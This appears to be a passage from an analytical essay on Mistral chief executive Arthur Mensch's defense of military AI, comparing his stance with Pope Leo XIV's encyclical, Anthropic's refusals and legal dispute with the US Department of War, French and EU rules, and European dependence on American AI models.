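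On 28 May Mensch used the same argument against Pope Leo XIV. Three days earlier the Pope had published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* called for the world to "disarm" AI. According to The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026), the Pope wants meaningful human control over lethal action, decisions that people can trace afterwards, and international rules to slow the arms race. He accepts military force only as self-defense "in the strictest sense". RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) reports that Mensch answered that "we're all for peace", but that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as its adversaries are threatening.

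The Next Web pointed out that both men accept self-defense but disagree about what it requires. They may not disagree about traceability. A command system can record who approved each strike, as Helsing's Clarity does, and an army that keeps such records is at very little disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't. Human control is also practical in most attacks on fixed targets, where officers have minutes or hours to decide.

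Air defense is a harder case. Suppose thirty small drones are a minute away from a base. An operator who must approve every shot has two seconds for each drone and will probably miss some. The commander could instead authorize the defense system to fire at anything that enters a marked block of airspace in the next ten minutes. A person has then made a decision, but the system could shoot down a friendly drone, or a light aircraft that has strayed off course, before anyone has looked at it. Mensch's general argument about adversaries doesn't settle whether that is enough human control.

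Mensch's argument is strongest against a demand that Europe alone give up military AI. A treaty that also bound Russia would answer much of it, though Russia has voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons. The argument also supports European military AI in general and gives little reason for Mistral in particular to be involved. For example, AMIAD's software for aiming a cannon at small drones is the kind of defense Mensch described, and Mistral has no known part in it.

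### Who decides how an army uses AI

"Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch told AFP. He argued that a defense ministry has much more legitimacy to make those choices than a company supplying the technology. He asked "who are we to tell soldiers" what they may do, and called people who disagree "ideologues".

Mensch had given the inquiry a more careful answer when its chair, the deputy Philippe Latombe, asked what ethical limits Mistral had set for itself in defense. He said the company has a "duty to advise" and can explain to the army, from the start of a project, how a tool works and how reliable it is. The army then decides how to use it, he said, because it has a democratic legitimacy that Mistral lacks. He assured the deputies that the army was using AI reasonably and within the technology's limits, but gave no examples.

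Mensch also told them that Mistral's systems leave important decisions to people, and that about ten designers work on how people and machines interact. He acknowledged that people tend to be a little lazy, and that the more the machine does for them, the less they think. If Mistral's designers decide how much evidence an officer sees before clicking "approve", then whether or not the company wants it, it already has some influence over how the army uses its products.

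Latombe had mentioned Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, because it had taken a different position a few months earlier. The US military already used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Under a January strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

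Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026):

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up.
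- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei accepted that these may one day be critical to national defense. He argued that today's models are too unreliable for them, and offered to help with research to improve reliability. The department did not accept the offer.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Parnell, asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. He warned that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardize operations and put troops at risk. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, later told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a reasonable worry for a commander, because an army that builds its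 planning around a model needs to know that the supplier won't add a restriction in the middle of a war.

Besides ending a contract, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of defense work, and Anthropic sued. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished a critic. She doubted that the government feared sabotage, since the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).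 The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether suppliers should set limits.

Mensch and the Pentagon agree that a supplier should not restrict what an army lawfully does with its products. Mistral's way of working also suits the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump told agencies in June to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Mistral would find it hard to do either to a model on the French ministry's own servers. The Pentagon demanded this arrangement from an unwilling supplier, whereas the French ministry is not known to have threatened anyone to get it.

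Amodei's position is closer to Mensch's than the word "ideologues" suggests. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A company that declines to sell for a certain purpose is not commanding anyone. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that a government that distrusts a supplier can stop doing business with it. That argument is less convincing when the army has few alternatives or would need months to switch.

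The two approaches differ in practice when a supplier knows its product isn't good enough. Suppose a general wants a model to pick targets on its own, but the company's engineers know that it too often mistakes farm trucks for military ones. Under Mensch's "duty to advise", the engineers warn the general, who then decides. Under Amodei's approach, the company refuses. The first approach fails if the army ignores good advice, while the second depends on the judgment of unelected executives, who may be wrong about the technology or the war.

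Mensch's position is harder to defend on surveillance. An elected government's legitimacy depends partly on citizens' freedom to oppose it, so its mandate is less reassuring when it wants to monitor those citizens.

Mistral declined to tell the news site Trending Topics whether its contracts exclude mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Confidentiality could be the reason. But Mensch testified that Mistral claims no right to oversee how the French ministry ultimately uses its products, so the French contract probably contains neither exclusion.

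Other large developers had already loosened their rules. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, though it still barred people from using its services to develop weapons or harm others. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, six days before Mistral and Helsing announced their partnership. Senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Mensch's argument about adversaries is similar, but Mistral, unlike Google, did not have to withdraw a comparable promise.

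### What the state's rules require

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral works within a framework that has democratic legitimacy. That framework leaves the ministry a lot of room.

France wants to ban fully autonomous weapons if nobody can guarantee that they comply with international law, and to regulate weapons with partial autonomy. The armed forces ministry set out this position in March 2026 in answer to a deputy, Michèle Tabarot, who had asked about the dangers of military AI (the Assemblée nationale's *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*). Because of the condition about international law, a ministry confident that a fully autonomous weapon would comply could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. France also advocates the ban in international talks, which is weaker than putting it in a French statute.

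The distinction between the two kinds of weapon has confused people outside the ministry as well. *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, a paper from EGE, a French school of economic warfare, recommends explaining the distinction better so that people stop seeing it as a "flou stratégique" (strategic vagueness).

The ministry has had a defense ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, since 2019. At the minister's request, the committee produced an opinion on military AI with nine principles and twelve recommendations. The first principle is that France will use armed force only in accordance with international law. The ministry can decide not to follow the committee's advice.

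The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Mistral still has duties under the Act for the general-purpose models it sells commercially, such as documenting them, but these duties don't restrict how an army uses a model. The laws of war still apply, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires France to check that new weapons are lawful, though the government carries out that check itself.

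### Choosing customers

"Our responsibility is of course to choose who we work with," Mensch told AFP. He testified that Mistral works with the French ministry and with allies of France, and that export controls apply because its technology has both civilian and military uses.

A supplier has the most power before it signs, when it can still say no, and its customer may change afterwards. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, well before the three-year framework agreement runs out. If the next government wanted to use Mistral's models in ways that the company's founders found abhorrent, the copies on the ministry's servers would keep working. Mistral could decline to renew the agreement and stop supplying new versions, but Mensch would have trouble justifying this, since the new government would have the same democratic legitimacy that he cited in defense of the old one.

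That argument also fits some customers better than others. Singapore's armed forces are a Mistral customer. The country holds elections, but the same party has governed since before independence, and it is a defense partner of France rather than a treaty ally. Mistral may have good reasons to trust Singapore, but it is not known to have published criteria for which governments it would turn away.

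Resale is another problem. Suppose Airbus built a small Mistral model into a surveillance aircraft and, some years later, sold the aircraft to a government that Mistral would have refused. Arms exports need a state license, so the authorities could stop the sale, but Mistral would have no say unless its contract with Airbus required its consent to resale. Manufacturers would probably dislike such a clause, because their own customers would worry about a software company having a veto, much as the Pentagon did.

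Mistral cannot choose who uses its downloadable models. Mensch told the inquiry that the company had given its early models "to the world". Asked about AI running out of control, he told AFP that "we always deploy models and systems in environments where we can unplug them". That is less reassuring given that the ministry would have to unplug models on its own servers, and anyone who had downloaded a model would have to unplug their own copy.

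### Dependence on American models

Mensch also argued that relying on foreign AI is a military danger. He told the inquiry that AI is now at the heart of military operations centers, and that a country that has to import it can be denied access. He was arguing for bargaining power rather than isolation, since a country that makes and exports some of its own digital services has something to negotiate with.

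His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws in software. Mensch said it was unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to undo. Scanning also carries a security risk. A model has to read the code to find flaws, and if it runs on an American company's servers, the code and a list of its weaknesses could end up there.

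A month later, on 12 June, the US government gave him a better example when it cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

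French officials reacted strongly to the order. *Dependance Day ?* (2026), by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, called it a real "kill switch" and named Mistral as one of the few places in France where developers can work on the most advanced AI. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026) records the economy minister, Roland Lescure, telling deputies that France must depend only on itself in defense. He added that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace Palantir, the American company behind Maven, with a French supplier, ChapsVision.

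The episode shows that Mensch's fear was realistic, but it is weaker evidence that France needs Mistral specifically. The order worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Washington could not have switched off an American open-weight model on a French ministry's own server, although it could have stopped France from getting the next version. Mistral has foreign dependencies too. It trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Mensch testified that venture capital firms, many of them American, own less than 30 percent of the company. He said that Mistral turns down offers to buy it and intends to stay independent.

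Mensch also had a commercial interest. In the same testimony, he asked European governments to concentrate their spending on AI, the part of the digital economy where he considered Europe strong. He accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear" and claimed that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability publicly credited to Mythos. Two weeks later, he confirmed to AFP that Mistral was developing a cybersecurity product, which he expected to be available within the year.

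Mensch's claim about Mythos is less impressive than it sounds, because finding a flaw that someone else has already described is much easier than discovering it in millions of lines of code. A model could find every flaw on the published list and still miss the next serious one. An army that rejected the better tool would avoid the risk of letting it scan military code, but an enemy might then find the flaws first. The EU was meanwhile negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their best cybersecurity models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*.

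Mensch ended his testimony by warning that France could become a "vassal state", and the inquiry shared his concern about dependence. Its report, adopted on 8 July after hearings with 112 people, described a France "vassalized" by American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026).

Mensch's views on military use have drawn much less public debate in France. The only deputy besides Latombe to press him on ethics was Arnaud Saint-Martin, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, who asked what ethical safeguards governed Mistral's business. Mensch talked about reducing bias in the models' answers and making their code secure, and did not return to weapons. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales of their technology to Israeli and US forces, but campaign groups, scholars and Mistral's own staff have said little publicly against Mistral's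 defense work.
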